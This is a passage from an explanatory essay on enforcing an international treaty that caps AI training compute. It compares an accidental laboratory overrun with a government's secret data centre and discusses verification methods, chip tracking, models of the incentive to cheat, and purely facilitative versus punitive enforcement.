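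Secrecy also allows abuse. The government in version B might send the technical body a vague report about "unregistered equipment" and later argue that it had disclosed everything. The body's staff might keep quiet about serious breaches for fear that publicity would destroy the treaty. A deadline for telling all the parties about a breach, waived if inspectors confirmed that the breach had ended, would limit both problems.

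### Verification that raises the chance of detection

In version A, the chance of detecting the overrun may already be high, because inspectors would have approved the run and could monitor it. A report would mainly save time and show that the laboratory could be trusted.

Version B is much harder to detect. With a standing amnesty, the government would confess only if the chance of detection were at least 70 per cent. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of detecting violations:

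- security features built into AI chips
- devices that monitor data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

If each of the six methods independently had a 20 per cent chance of exposing the data centre, the combined chance would be about 74 per cent, just enough in the example. But the three technical methods still need substantial research, and security features in chips cannot help if the government uses older chips without them. The three methods that rely on people would give only about 49 per cent, which is not enough. Even that estimate may be too high, because a government that is good at hiding a building from spies is probably also good at choosing discreet staff.

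Baker and colleagues think that each method could verify compliance on its own when fully developed, and do not claim that each has only a 20 per cent chance. If they are right, the combined chance could be far above 70 per cent. But their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed, and nobody has tested a complete system against a government determined to defeat it.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for secret buildings will be enough. They would instead track new chips from the factory, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. This could stop a government from acquiring 10,000 new chips unnoticed, but it would do less about chips bought before the treaty.

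Detection also has to come early enough. The 10,000 chips in version B would pass the cap in about 1.2 days, but Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous. At the same speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take almost four months, which would give inspectors time to act. Scher and colleagues also want to ban research into more efficient training, because it would shorten that time. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After two years of such progress, the government could get the same result in about 13 days.

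More verification also worsens the transparency–security trade-off. Scher and colleagues want countries to gather their chips in a few registered sites, partly so that other countries could disable them more easily if the treaty failed. Even a government with no plan to exceed the cap would therefore have a reason to keep some chips elsewhere.

### The case for a purely facilitative treaty

Some governments might reject these penalties and accept only a treaty under which members received only advice and technical help after a breach. Such a treaty would probably attract more members, which matters a great deal. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A strict treaty that drove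 away several capable countries could therefore fail sooner than a mild one that kept them in.

A facilitative treaty would also suit version A. The laboratory needs help counting its operations, and other laboratories benefit from hearing about the error quickly. Early warnings would be even more valuable if a model behaved dangerously during training, because a rival might be about to run the same experiment. Governments that shared such warnings for several years might trust one another enough to accept inspections.

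Penalties may matter less if leaders are sufficiently afraid of the technology. In Aarne and Petrie's model, two powers each decide whether to keep an AI agreement or secretly break it. They set the value of keeping it at 1. Breaking it leads to a race, which may end in a catastrophe for both sides. Cheating does not pay if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × cheater's chance of winning < 1

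If winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the cap, and losing or catastrophe is worth nothing, the decision to cheat depends on the odds. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a power will cheat only if it expects at least a 74 per cent chance of winning when catastrophe is avoided. If the chance of catastrophe is above a third, a power never gains by cheating. Leaders who believed this would keep the cap without any threat of sanctions.

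The argument is weaker for leaders who are less worried or more ambitious. With winning worth 2 and the chance of catastrophe still 10 per cent, a power will cheat if its chance of winning is above 56 per cent, which a secret head start could give it. Aarne and Petrie also assume that the other side abandons the agreement as soon as it discovers the cheating, which is itself a penalty. If the parties promised to answer every breach only with advice, a cheater could keep its head start while its rivals continued to hold back.

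In version B, a purely facilitative treaty would have to offer the government at least 150 to disclose its data centre, which could tempt others to build one to collect the payment. Technical help would be worth little to a government that knew what it was doing.

If breaches went unpunished, honest members would suffer too. Baker and colleagues note that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same. A government that suspected a rival of running a secret data centre, and knew that nothing would happen if inspectors found it, would have a good reason to start its own. The treaty might then fail to restrain its members even if none of them left.

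As a compromise, the parties could begin with a facilitative treaty and add penalties later. Scher and colleagues sketch a sequence in which the United States and China first exchange limited information, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later accept a cap and inspections. This would let the technical body practise on cases like version A before it faced a deliberate breach. But Scher and colleagues also think that large secret government data centres probably do not exist yet, and that governments may build them as they recognise the value of superintelligence. If the early stages last for years, some governments could use the time to prepare version B. The parties could reduce that risk by tracking new chips from the start, even if they added penalties later.
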